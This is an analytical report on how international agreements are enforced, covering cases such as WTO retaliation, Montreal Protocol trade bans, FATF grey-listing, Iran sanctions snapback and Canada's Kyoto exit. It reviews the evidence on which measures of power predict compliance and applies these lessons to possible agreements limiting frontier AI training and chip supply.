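The World Trade Organization (WTO) can punish a member only by permitting another member to raise tariffs on it. It can't impose fines. A panel rules on a complaint, and either side can appeal. The loser then gets a reasonable period to change its policy, normally no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member, for permission to retaliate. The WTO's rules call this suspending "concessions". The body agrees unless every member objects, including the one that asked. If the loser disputes the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator has 60 days to set one "equivalent" to the damage, and neither side can appeal the decision, according to Anderson's *Peculiarities of retaliation in WTO dispute settlement*.

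The dispute over the Byrd Amendment shows how slowly WTO enforcement can work. The amendment, which the US Congress passed in 2000, gave the money from certain import duties to the American companies that had asked for those duties, so they benefited twice. Eleven WTO members complained and won. The United States missed its deadline at the end of 2003, and India was among the members that asked to impose extra duties on American goods, according to HSE (2011), a Russian university. The arbitrators took about seven months instead of 60 days. They let each complainant retaliate annually by up to 72% of the payments linked to its own exports, so $100 million in payments would allow duties collecting $72 million. The WTO gave permission in November 2004, almost four years after the first complaint. The European Union and Canada began retaliating in May 2005, and Congress repealed the amendment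 in February 2006, though payments on earlier imports continued.

India never used its permission to retaliate. Vidigal, a trade lawyer, finds that complainants seldom retaliate when permitted and value the right mainly as a threat. Retaliation makes imports more expensive for the retaliating country's own buyers, and a small country's tariffs hardly hurt a large one. Taylor, a law professor, adds that some losing states have manipulated the rules to avoid compliance for long periods, sometimes permanently.

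A penalty deters less the later it comes. In the earlier example of a chip-dependent party, a 50% chance of detection was enough to deter a violation if the penalty came a year later. If the penalty came after four years, the required chance would rise to 89%.

An "equivalent" penalty is also too small for violations that are easy to hide. A tariff is public, so the victim always notices. But if a violator expected to be caught only half the time, a penalty equal to the damage would average out to half the damage. WTO retaliation also doesn't cover harm done before the deadline.

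A powerful WTO member can now stop the dispute process before it reaches retaliation. Zdravković's *The Relationship Between the DSU Articles 21(5) and 22* describes how the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until too few remained to hear cases, which deadlocked the system in December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that can't hear the case, so the ruling never takes effect and the winner can't get permission to retaliate. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

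### Trade bans and aid under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with states that stay outside it. *Article 4* of the treaty required parties to ban imports of the first group of controlled gases from non-parties from 1990, and later amendments extended the ban to other gases.

Members that fall behind usually get help first. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can raise a case, or the struggling party can report itself. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) gives the accused party three months to reply to a complaint and requires the secretariat to send the case to a committee of ten parties within six months. A party involved in a case can't help write the recommendation, even if it sits on the committee. The meeting of all the parties then chooses from a list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex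 V*: assistance, a caution, or suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade rights.

North Korea went through every stage. The treaty's fund had approved $23.6 million to help it comply (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXII/6*). In 2019, North Korea broke its limits on HCFCs, gases used mainly for cooling, and it submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023. It had promised to produce none that year but reported producing 24.77 tonnes, weighted by the damage the gases do to the ozone layer. It ignored repeated requests for an explanation. In November 2025, the parties prohibited all HCFC trade with North Korea until it complied (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/12*). Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers environmental talks, called the recommendation to suspend a party's trade a first under the protocol.

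The parties seem to care more about cooperation than about the size of a violation. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its 2024 limit on HFCs, another group of cooling gases, by 82%, while North Korea exceeded its HCFC consumption limit that year by only 1.4%. But Saint Vincent had explained itself and offered a plan, although the plan would take until 2035. The committee recommended a caution, a better plan and continued aid, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decisions adopted by the Implementation Committee* (2025).

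Russia was a better test, because neither of those countries had much power to resist. In 1995, Russia told the other parties that it could not stop producing banned gases by the 1996 deadline. They offered funding but restricted Russia's exports over its objections, and Russia ended production in 2000. The political scientist David Victor assessed the procedure after six years and judged that the committee had made the protocol more effective.

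Experts estimate that the aid needed for 2027 to 2029 is $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, but the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The procedure also depends on knowing whom to punish. North Korea reported its own excess, but atmospheric measurements of another gas, HFC-23, don't match what countries report, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Such a mismatch does not by itself identify a violator.

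### Public lists and the banks that read them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it is not based on a treaty. Its members and partner bodies review each country's laws and how well those laws work. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. After that, FATF can put it on a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. FATF asks governments to require extra checks on transactions with countries on its "black list" and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures.

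When FATF grey-lists a country, banks respond on their own by checking transactions more carefully, charging more or ending their business there, so FATF doesn't have to persuade each government to impose a penalty. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. However, countries in financial trouble may be more likely to be listed, and statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of that trouble from the effect of listing.

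Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, the government had to complete 34 tasks, including prosecuting people who financed terrorism. In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. The timing suggests that the listing helped bring about his conviction, but the United States was also pressing Pakistan directly.

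FATF decides by consensus, so a country's allies can affect whether it is listed. According to press reports at the time, China and Saudi Arabia first opposed listing Pakistan but then dropped their opposition, and Turkey could not block the listing alone. Large economies are better protected from listing. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but its other results were good enough to keep it off the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it.

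### The sanctions that no veto could stop

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and a mechanism that diplomats call "snapback" ensured that no member could veto their return. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

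On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran (Arms Control Association, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, while nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed in the Council, and the UN reimposed the sanctions the next day (CFR, 2025). Six earlier resolutions applied again (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025).

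States took years to decide to use the procedure, which then took 30 days. France told the Council that Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019. China replied that the United States had caused this by leaving the deal in 2018, which deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised. The procedure could not settle that dispute because it required no finding of guilt. The British representative said a state only had to notify the Council of what it believed was a serious violation. Requiring only a notification makes a penalty faster to impose but also easier to abuse.

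Russia and China could not block the return of UN sanctions on Iran. They rejected its legality, but other states still had to apply the sanctions. The punishment also set back verification, as Iran said it would suspend a new agreement on cooperation with nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

### Canada leaves Kyoto

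The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries. A country that exceeded its limit for 2008 to 2012 would have to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. If its limit was 100 million tonnes and it emitted 120 million, its next limit would be cut by 26 million tonnes. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell emission permits. A ten-member enforcement branch would apply these penalties.

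Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to reduce its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but they rose. In December 2011, it announced it would leave the protocol. Its environment minister said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on permits. The protocol allowed any party to withdraw with a year's notice, so Canada had left by December 2012, before the final count of its emissions was complete.

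The penalty was also flawed because it reduced a future allowance that the violator would help negotiate, so a country could ask for a generous limit or refuse to accept one. Canada also lost no trade by leaving, whereas a country that left the Montreal Protocol would have risked falling under its ban on trade with non-parties.

Governments did not fix Kyoto's penalties in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which has no enforcement provisions (Hovi and Skodvin, *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, 2017). Its compliance committee offers help instead. In 2025, the committee consulted countries that had struggled to submit their climate plans or progress reports, including 63 that had trouble with the plans (Africa Eco News, *COP30*, 2025).

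### Do violators need help or punishment?

The Paris approach resembles what Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes recommended in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign and that most violations have other causes. A treaty may be ambiguous, so that two governments honestly disagree about what it requires. A government may lack the money, officials or control over its own companies that it needs to comply. The social and economic changes a treaty requires also take time. Sanctions do little to fix these problems, and they are costly and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred openness, help and persuasion. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

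Replying in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was usually high but questioned what it meant. A state that planned to build 90 missiles can comply perfectly with a limit of 100 without changing its plans. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A limit of 40 missiles would be deep, and each side would gain much more by cheating. This view, known as the enforcement school, holds that deep agreements need stronger penalties, and that a record made up mostly of shallow agreements can't show that penalties are unnecessary.

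The cases here partly support each side. Saint Vincent fits the managerial account, since it reported its excess and sought more time. The Byrd Amendment doesn't fit, because the WTO's ruling was clear and Congress could have repealed the amendment at any time, but it acted only after retaliation began. Canada doesn't fit either, since it understood its promise and could have bought permits. The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press, but its success is hard to credit to either approach because it combined aid with trade penalties, and industry found substitutes at a tolerable cost.

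A particular violation can be judged by what the party does after the rule has been clarified and help has arrived. North Korea had both and stopped answering questions. A compute limit that made a leading AI developer give up its next model would be what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call "deep", meaning that it would require a large departure from what the developer would otherwise have done. Good compliance with today's promises to hold talks is therefore little evidence of whether such a limit would last.

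### Why compliance records mislead

As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, good compliance with the International Monetary Fund's rules on payments may partly reflect which states accepted them. Members can formally accept a duty not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons found in 2000 that states that accepted this duty complied more. Von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that many had removed their restrictions before they signed, and that this selection explained much of the apparent effect. Simmons and Hopkins then compared similar states with and without the commitment and still found an effect. The commitment probably both attracted states that were already inclined to comply and increased compliance among those that signed.

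Studies of imposed sanctions can make penalties look weaker than they are, because they leave out the states that the threat deterred. Suppose 100 states consider cheating and the threat of sanctions stops 80 of them. The other 20 cheat and are sanctioned, and four of those give in. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although either the threat or the sanctions worked on 84 states. Negotiators may also reserve penalties for the most tempting violations, which would make treaties with penalties look less effective.

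The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects (Hoffman, in Democracy Without Borders). They analyzed the 82 better studies statistically, using 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

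*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that enforcement was the only design feature negotiators could change that was associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

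That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Penalties are not assigned to treaties at random, and states may accept them only where they already expect to comply. The studies also measured different outcomes, from child labour to pollution, so their average is weak evidence about any one kind of agreement. The results also don't show that an AI agreement could do without inspections. Transparency alone may achieve little, but a party can't punish a violation it never discovers. The finding does count against an agreement that only publishes violations, unless somebody acts on the published list, as banks do with FATF's.

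### What AI agreements could borrow

| Procedure | Version for AI | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on trade with non-parties | Sell advanced chips only to members | The governments that host chip production, and a way to stop resale |
| Aid before penalties | Pay for monitoring equipment and trained inspectors | A fund, and donors willing to share the technology |
| Public listing | List states or companies that fail an agreed review | Common standards, independent reviewers, and customers or investors who respond |
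| Snapback | Restore export controls that the deal had relaxed | A valuable benefit to withdraw, and a rule on who can trigger its loss |
| Authorised retaliation | Let an injured party suspend some of its own duties | A trusted arbitrator, and a way to put a value on the harm |

Listing would be the easiest to start, since FATF does it without a treaty. It could also cover companies. The White House Accord already promises outside audits, but without a common standard or published results, a list would have no basis. A list would put the most pressure on companies that need outside investors and customers, and very little on a secret military project.

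A chip ban on non-members would be stronger, and it would also discourage exits like Canada's, because a state that left would lose its supply. The few governments that host the key factories would have to join and accept lost sales. The ban would have less effect on a state that makes its own advanced chips, and it would encourage other states to start making them. Aid could help a small state run a chip register, but it would give the United States and China little reason to comply, because they already have the money to do so.

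Snapback fits a deal in which one side relaxes chip controls in return for limits on training. The penalty would need no new vote, and the violator's allies could not block it. But 30 days may be too long, because a large cluster can finish a banned training run in a few days. An AI version would probably need a temporary measure that starts with the notice, such as a halt to chip deliveries, and a quick outside review to discourage false accusations. Restoring controls would also not affect chips already delivered.

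Trade-style retaliation looks least suitable for enforcing a limit on dangerous training. It took years in the Byrd case, and nobody knows how to calculate a response "equivalent" to an increased risk of catastrophe. Retaliating by suspending the injured party's own limits would add to the danger. Retaliation might work for narrower promises, such as sharing chips or opening markets, where an arbitrator could estimate the loss.

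States would first have to agree to any of these procedures in negotiations, where the major states can usually refuse a penalty they dislike. Hovi and Skodvin, who studied five treaties and interviewed 14 practitioners and experts, argue that the United States supports enforcement when it expects the penalties to change other countries' behaviour much more than its own. They think the same logic probably applies to other states. If so, the United States would prefer a chip cut-off to a penalty that affected American AI companies, and China would prefer the reverse. A deal between them might therefore need a different penalty for each country, aimed at something that country would hate to lose.

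## Which measures of capacity predict whether a deal is kept?

A penalty deters only if someone can detect the violation and impose it, and some countries lack the means to comply in the first place. Keeping an agreement therefore depends on three capacities:

- The capacity to detect is a party's ability to find out that another is cheating, for example with satellites, inspectors or informers. It raises p in the compliance condition.
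- The capacity to punish, or retaliation capacity, is the harm a party can inflict on a violator at a cost it is willing to bear. It raises F.
- The capacity to comply is a party's ability to do what it promised. The compliance condition has no term for this, because the model assumes that a party can comply whenever it chooses to.

A small state with excellent intelligence services might detect every violation but be unable to punish any, so a single ranking of "power" can mislead.

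### What counts as a prediction

A capacity indicator is a measurable feature of a party, such as its share of the world's AI chips, that might show how well it can detect violations, punish them or comply. To show that an indicator predicts compliance, researchers must measure it before they know the outcome and compare many agreements, including ones the parties kept. Single cases can support opposing theories. For example, Russia, a major nuclear power, stopped New START inspections, and North Korea, which has a small economy, exceeded its limits under the Montreal Protocol.

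A stricter test would use the indicator to predict whether parties kept agreements that weren't used to find the pattern. The main studies of trade disputes and alliances don't include such a test. They describe past records, and the pattern may not continue.

### Can the complainant hurt the accused?

The clearest evidence on retaliation capacity comes from trade. *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (Bown 2004) tests whether a country accused of breaking trade rules concedes more when the complainant could harm it more. It covers 174 disputes between 1973 and 1998 under the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It measures retaliation capacity by the share of the accused country's exports that went to the complainant, since the complainant could raise tariffs on those goods. It measures concessions by the growth in the accused country's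 imports of the disputed product from the complainant, from the year before the dispute began to three years after it ended.

After adjustment for the accused country and other factors, each extra percentage point of export share was associated with 2.3% to 3.0% more import growth. Suppose one complainant buys 10% of the accused country's exports, another buys 30%, and both start with the same sales of the disputed product. Under Bown's fullest model, the larger customer's sales would end up about 68% higher than the smaller one's.

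The pattern also appeared among complainants other than the United States. Bown also detected no difference between the WTO years and the GATT years, when an accused country could veto official permission to retaliate. A formal ruling against the accused had no consistent effect. This fits Vidigal's finding that complainants value the right to retaliate mainly as a threat.

Imports are an imperfect measure of compliance, because an accused country could buy more from a powerful complainant and less from everyone else without opening its market. Bown also lacked good data on domestic politics, and the fullest model explains only 38% of the variation in import growth. The export share was measured in the year the dispute ended, so it precedes the final import figures but not the dispute.

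A companion study by Bown (2004) found that threats of retaliation also influence the outcome when developing countries complain. It supports the first result, but it isn't an independent replication.

Researchers disagree more about whether power affects who complains. Horn, Mavroidis and Nordström concluded in 1999 that the value and variety of a country's trade explain its number of complaints fairly well, without taking power into account. Bown (2005) objects that their method assumes violations are spread evenly across trading partners. Other research suggests that countries unable to retaliate are more often the target of some kinds of rule-breaking. If so, weak countries both suffer more violations and get less when they complain.

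Breuss, in *WTO Dispute Settlement from an Economic Perspective*, is more negative about retaliation. In simulations of three disputes between the European Union and the United States, tariff retaliation was ineffective and hard to control. But Breuss simulated the economic effects of tariffs and did not compare compliance records.

### Do shifts in power break alliances?

Military alliances offer a longer record than trade disputes, and their promises concern security, but researchers have struggled to establish how often states keep them. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) challenged earlier findings that allies joined a war only about 25% of the time. Many treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war may not have broken a promise. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) used new data and found that states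 kept their commitments about 75% of the time.

That figure doesn't hold for recent decades. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the analysis to 2003 and found that states honoured about half of their commitments overall, but only 22% after 1945, compared with 66% before. An indicator that predicted compliance well in the nineteenth century could therefore predict it poorly in the twenty-first.

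*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) tracks 304 alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989 and records whether and how each had ended by 2001. Of these, 105 ended in a violation and 75 in a renegotiation of the main obligations. Most of the others expired on schedule, ended when a member lost its independence, or were still in force.

They measured power by a state's share of the world total on a standard index of national capabilities. They recorded a change if either ally's share had risen or fallen by more than 10% since the alliance began. A rise from 20% to just over 22% would count.

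They then compared hazard rates of violation, roughly the chance that an alliance that has survived so far will end in a violation in the coming year. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Feature of the alliance | Hazard of violation | Hazard of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Either ally's power has changed by more than 10% | 154% higher | No clear difference |
| One ally is a major power and the other is not | 59% lower | 46% lower |
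| The treaty also covers non-military cooperation | 62% lower | No clear difference |
| Each step up in peacetime military coordination, on a three-level scale | 102% higher | No clear difference |

The 154% is a central estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from about 40% to 360%. For early endings in general, thresholds from 5% to 30% gave results similar to those from the 10% threshold.

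Both a rise and a fall in power count as a change. An ally that grows weaker can contribute less, while one that grows stronger may no longer need help. But the indicator can also show a change when the balance between the allies stays the same, because each ally's share of world power falls if a third country grows.

Discouragingly, changes in allies' power had no clear effect on whether they renegotiated their treaty. Treaties with a fixed term or an agreed way out had a 168% higher hazard of renegotiation than other treaties, but about the same hazard of violation. An expiry date in an AI agreement might therefore make revision easier without making cheating less likely.

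Earlier studies disagree about alliances between unequal partners. Morrow found in 1991 that alliances between major and minor powers lasted longer, but Bennett's 1997 analysis did not confirm this. They may disagree partly because both studied how long alliances lasted, which is a poor measure of whether states kept them. In Leeds and Savun's data, alliances that ended in a violation lasted 8.8 years on average, longer than the 7.9 years for those that expired on schedule.

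A state's leadership can also change after a deal, along with its capacity. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* covers alliances from 1919 to 2001 and finds that non-democracies were more likely to abandon alliances early when new leaders drew their support from different groups in society than their predecessors had. A forecast based only on military or computing power would miss such a change.

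### What keeps a ceasefire in place?

Ceasefires are a closer parallel to an agreement between rivals than alliances are, because former enemies have more reason to distrust each other than allies do. Werner argued in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) that war returns when a shift in relative power gives one side reason to demand better terms, and found support for this in the record of wars between states.

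Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, found that the content of an agreement affects how long peace lasts, even after accounting for relative capabilities, the cost of the war and the decisiveness of victory. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all had an effect in her analysis.

Peacekeepers and joint commissions can help each side find out what the other is doing, so this result is some evidence that detection helps. But peacekeepers may also stand between the armies, and their presence can make an attack politically damaging for the attacker. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better information.

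*Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) argued in reply that such measures are often inadequate if one side thinks it could get better terms by fighting again. It found that ceasefires made under pressure from third parties were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which battle results had consistently favored the same side, probably because both sides then had a similar idea of what terms to expect.

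The two studies are compatible. Monitoring can reassure parties that accept the terms, but it helps less when a party thinks the terms no longer reflect its strength. On this view, the balance of power matters mainly relative to the terms of the deal. A state with 20% of the world's AI computing might accept a limit that suits its position and reject the same limit once it has 40%.

*Why Peace Endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports Fortna's finding that the relative size of the government's army made no significant difference to whether peace lasted after a civil war. United Nations peacekeeping reduced the risk of a breakdown by about 50% between the end of the Cold War and 1999. Economic development also mattered, perhaps partly because richer governments are better able to carry out what they promised.

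### Power and administration in the European Union

The capacity to comply is easier to study in the European Union, where member states must apply the same laws and the European Commission takes action against those that don't. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) covers more than 6,000 violations that the Commission officially recorded between 1978 and 1999. It compares each state's number of violations with its power, such as its voting weight, and with the efficiency of its bureaucracy.

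Political power and bureaucratic efficiency had opposite effects on compliance. Powerful states were the most likely to break EU law, and small states with efficient bureaucracies had the best record. A state can therefore be both powerful enough to resist the Commission and too disorganised to comply, and administrative help would address only the disorganisation.

The Commission's records rely partly on complaints. A large country has more companies and residents who might complain, so it could accumulate more recorded violations without breaking the law more often. It is also uncertain how far the result applies outside the EU. Member states have accepted a common court and depend on one another in many fields, which would not be true of rival governments negotiating about AI.

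### Why cartels fall apart

Companies that secretly fix prices have to enforce their own agreements, since no court will help them. Cartels harm customers, but their record shows how competitors monitor and punish one another. Companies that promise joint restraint on AI might have to do the same, by lawful means.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels, separating those that competition authorities broke up from those that collapsed by themselves. Changes in the companies' own patience, inferred from their finances, significantly affected how long a cartel lasted, while market interest rates did not. This supports the role of d, the discount factor, in the compliance condition. A company in financial trouble may cheat for quick revenue even if its partners can still punish it as effectively as before.

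One study found that cartels lasted longer if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse without outside intervention. As with imposed sanctions, this finding covers only cases where the threat of punishment had already failed, and the study can't fully separate the effect of retaliation from that of the dispute that provoked it.

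In an earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow put the average life of a cartel at about five years. Cheating destroyed some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. An agreement among today's leading AI companies could also fail without any signatory cheating if a company outside it caught up.

### Level, balance or change?

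No study here fairly compares all three of the level of power, its balance and its rate of change. Leeds and Savun come closest, since their model includes both a change in power and a power gap between the partners. The change multiplies the hazard of violation by about 2.5 and the gap divides it by about 2.4, so neither is clearly the better predictor.

They also measured the total change since signing, so a 10% shift counts the same whether it took two years or twenty. Morrow's 1991 study looked at changes within five-year periods and found that such changes made alliances more likely to end. His measure is closer to a rate of change, but he counted terminations of any kind.

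A power gap also does not necessarily make an agreement stable. Morrow argues that unequal alliances last because the partners exchange different things, with the major power providing security and the minor power offering concessions on other matters. An agreement between two great powers would not have that advantage. Gibler adds that differences in capability between states change little over time and partly reflect when and where the states came into existence, so a study may mistake an effect of geography or history for an effect of the balance of power.

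Strong parties commit more violations in the European Union. Bown's results suggest that elsewhere this depends on whom the strong party is dealing with. A large economy that sends 2% of its exports to the complainant has little to fear, but it may give way to a complainant that buys 40%. Dependence between the particular parties is a better-supported indicator of the capacity to punish than overall size.

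### How the choice of partners distorts the results

Every estimate above comes from parties that entered an agreement or from disputes that somebody chose to bring. As in other treaty research, this selection can make the results misleading. The problem is worse for studies of power because strong states can refuse a deal more easily.

Comparing compliance only among signatories can make strong states look more reliable than weak ones because states differ in why they sign. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak states are offered the same treaty. Only 40 strong states sign, nearly all because the treaty suits them, and 36 comply. Under pressure, 90 weak states sign, and 54 comply. The compliance rate is then 90% for strong signatories and 60% for weak ones. But if the states that refused had been forced to join and only 20% of them had complied, 56 weak states would have complied in total, compared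 with 48 strong ones.

The direction of the bias differs between studies:

- In trade, a weak country may not complain if it expects to be ignored. The sample would then be missing many cases in which low retaliation capacity led to no compliance. Bown concludes that this would make the estimated effect too small.
- In alliances, states may avoid partners they expect to betray them. *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* notes that an unreliable ally defeats the main purposes of an alliance, although states sometimes sign with one anyway.
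- Friendly states may be more willing to add trade or other cooperation to a military treaty. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of such terms from the circumstances that led states to choose them, so the 62% reduction may partly reflect friendship.
- Among cartels, researchers mostly see the ones that authorities caught. The best-hidden cartels, which may also be the most stable, are missing.

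This problem affects the European data less because member states can't normally pick which EU laws to accept. Powerful members do help to write those laws, which should make compliance easier for them, but they still commit more violations. This makes the finding about power somewhat more convincing.

### Indicators for AI agreements

There is no known dataset of AI agreements that could be used to test these indicators. A dataset assembled today would contain few outcomes, because the US–China dialogue and the White House Accord both date from September 2026. The scores for the earlier White House commitments cover only 16 companies and measure what those companies disclosed.

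The AI equivalents in the table are therefore analogies. The ratings reflect how many agreements researchers examined, whether other studies agree, and how badly selection could distort the result. No indicator is rated "strong". The most obvious gap concerns detection. These studies test outside monitors, but none tests whether a party's own intelligence capability predicts whether others comply.

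| Indicator | How researchers measured it | Which way it points | Strength of evidence | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the other party | Share of the accused country's exports that the complainant buys | More dependence, more compliance | Moderate, from trade only | Share of a party's AI chips or chipmaking equipment that the other party could cut off |
| Change in power since signing | A change of more than 10% in either ally's share of world capabilities | More change, more violations | Moderate | Change in a party's share of the world's AI computing since the deal began |
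| Gap between the parties | Whether one ally is a major power and the other is not | Fewer violations in one study, conflicting results on duration | Weak to moderate | Gap in computing capacity or in the abilities of the best models |
| Overall power of the potential violator | Voting weight and similar measures in the EU | More power, more violations | Moderate in the EU, weak elsewhere | Total computing capacity and influence over the body that enforces the deal |
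| Administrative capacity | Efficiency of the national bureaucracy | More capacity, fewer violations | Moderate, from the EU only | A working chip register and enough trained inspectors, or a company's compliance staff |
| Outside monitoring | Presence of peacekeepers or a joint commission | More monitoring, longer peace | Moderate, but its importance is disputed | Inspectors in data centres, or embedded evaluators in companies |
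| A party's own ability to detect | Not tested in these studies | Theory predicts more compliance by others | None here | Satellites, intelligence services and technical experts |
| Patience | Financial condition of cartel members | More patience, longer agreements | Weak to moderate, from known cartels | A company's cash reserves, or a government's security in office |
| Other benefits tied to the deal | Whether a military treaty also covers non-military cooperation | More benefits, fewer violations | Weak to moderate | Chip sales or market access that a violator would lose |

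## Which parties could enforce an AI agreement today?

The United States could hurt most other parties by cutting off their supply of AI chips. No other government has comparable leverage over American AI companies, although China can retaliate in other ways. If AI agreements work like the trade disputes Bown describes, each party's power to enforce them depends on what it could withhold and which parties that would hurt.

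### The United States, China and the European Union

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips go. According to a report of the results in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China received less than 10%. The American share was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had little more than half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

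The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.5 months from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in training computing would give the United States a 13-month lead, but that Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

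| Indicator | Date | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power supplied | 2022 to June 2026 | About 72% | Under 10% | No separate figure |
| Lag behind the best models | 2026 | None | 6.5 to 7 months | No comparable estimate |
| Electricity generated | 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh | About 2,700 TWh |
| Scarce supply step | Late 2026 | Design of leading AI chips | Refining of rare earths | ASML's chipmaking machines |
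| Intelligence reach | Late 2026 | Worldwide | Worldwide | Mostly in the hands of member states |
| Market access it could deny | Late 2026 | Chips, cloud services and American customers | A large market for chips and electronics | About 450 million consumers |

The rows can't be combined into a ranking, because no fixed amount of electricity makes up for a missing chip. But China's electricity supply weakens the leverage the United States gets from controlling chips, because a country with plenty of power can run a larger number of less efficient chips.

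The computing figures also depend on what is counted. A count by country leaves the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's total. The figures also vary by type of work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity to run AI agents, but only 50% of its peak computing power. American rules keep most of these chips out of China, so China's share of the capacity to run agents is probably lower than its share of computing power.

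Intelligence reach is the hardest row to judge. Both the United States and China have reconnaissance satellites and large spy agencies, but there is no public estimate of how likely either is to find a hidden AI project.

China's best-tested source of leverage is its control of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. In October 2025, it announced broad new export controls on them. Within weeks, China and the United States reached a trade truce. China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended an export rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies. China could therefore make the United States give up some enforcement, at least for a time.

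The European Union has little computing power, but it can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under the AI Act. Such a fine could deter a company that sells in Europe, but it would have no effect on a secret military project.

### Chip-supply states and companies

Most of the governments that host the chip industry have few leading AI companies of their own, but they could stop chip production.

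| Party | What it controls | Date | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Production and packaging of nearly all advanced AI chips | 2026 | It relies on American support for its defence |
| Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest patterns | 2026 | ASML needs American parts |
| Japan | Important chipmaking materials and machines | 2026 | Its suppliers depend on foreign chipmakers |
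| South Korea | Two of the three makers of fast memory | 2026 | Both have factories in China |
| Nvidia | The design of chips that supply over 60% of AI computing | 2026 | It depends on TSMC and would lose sales |
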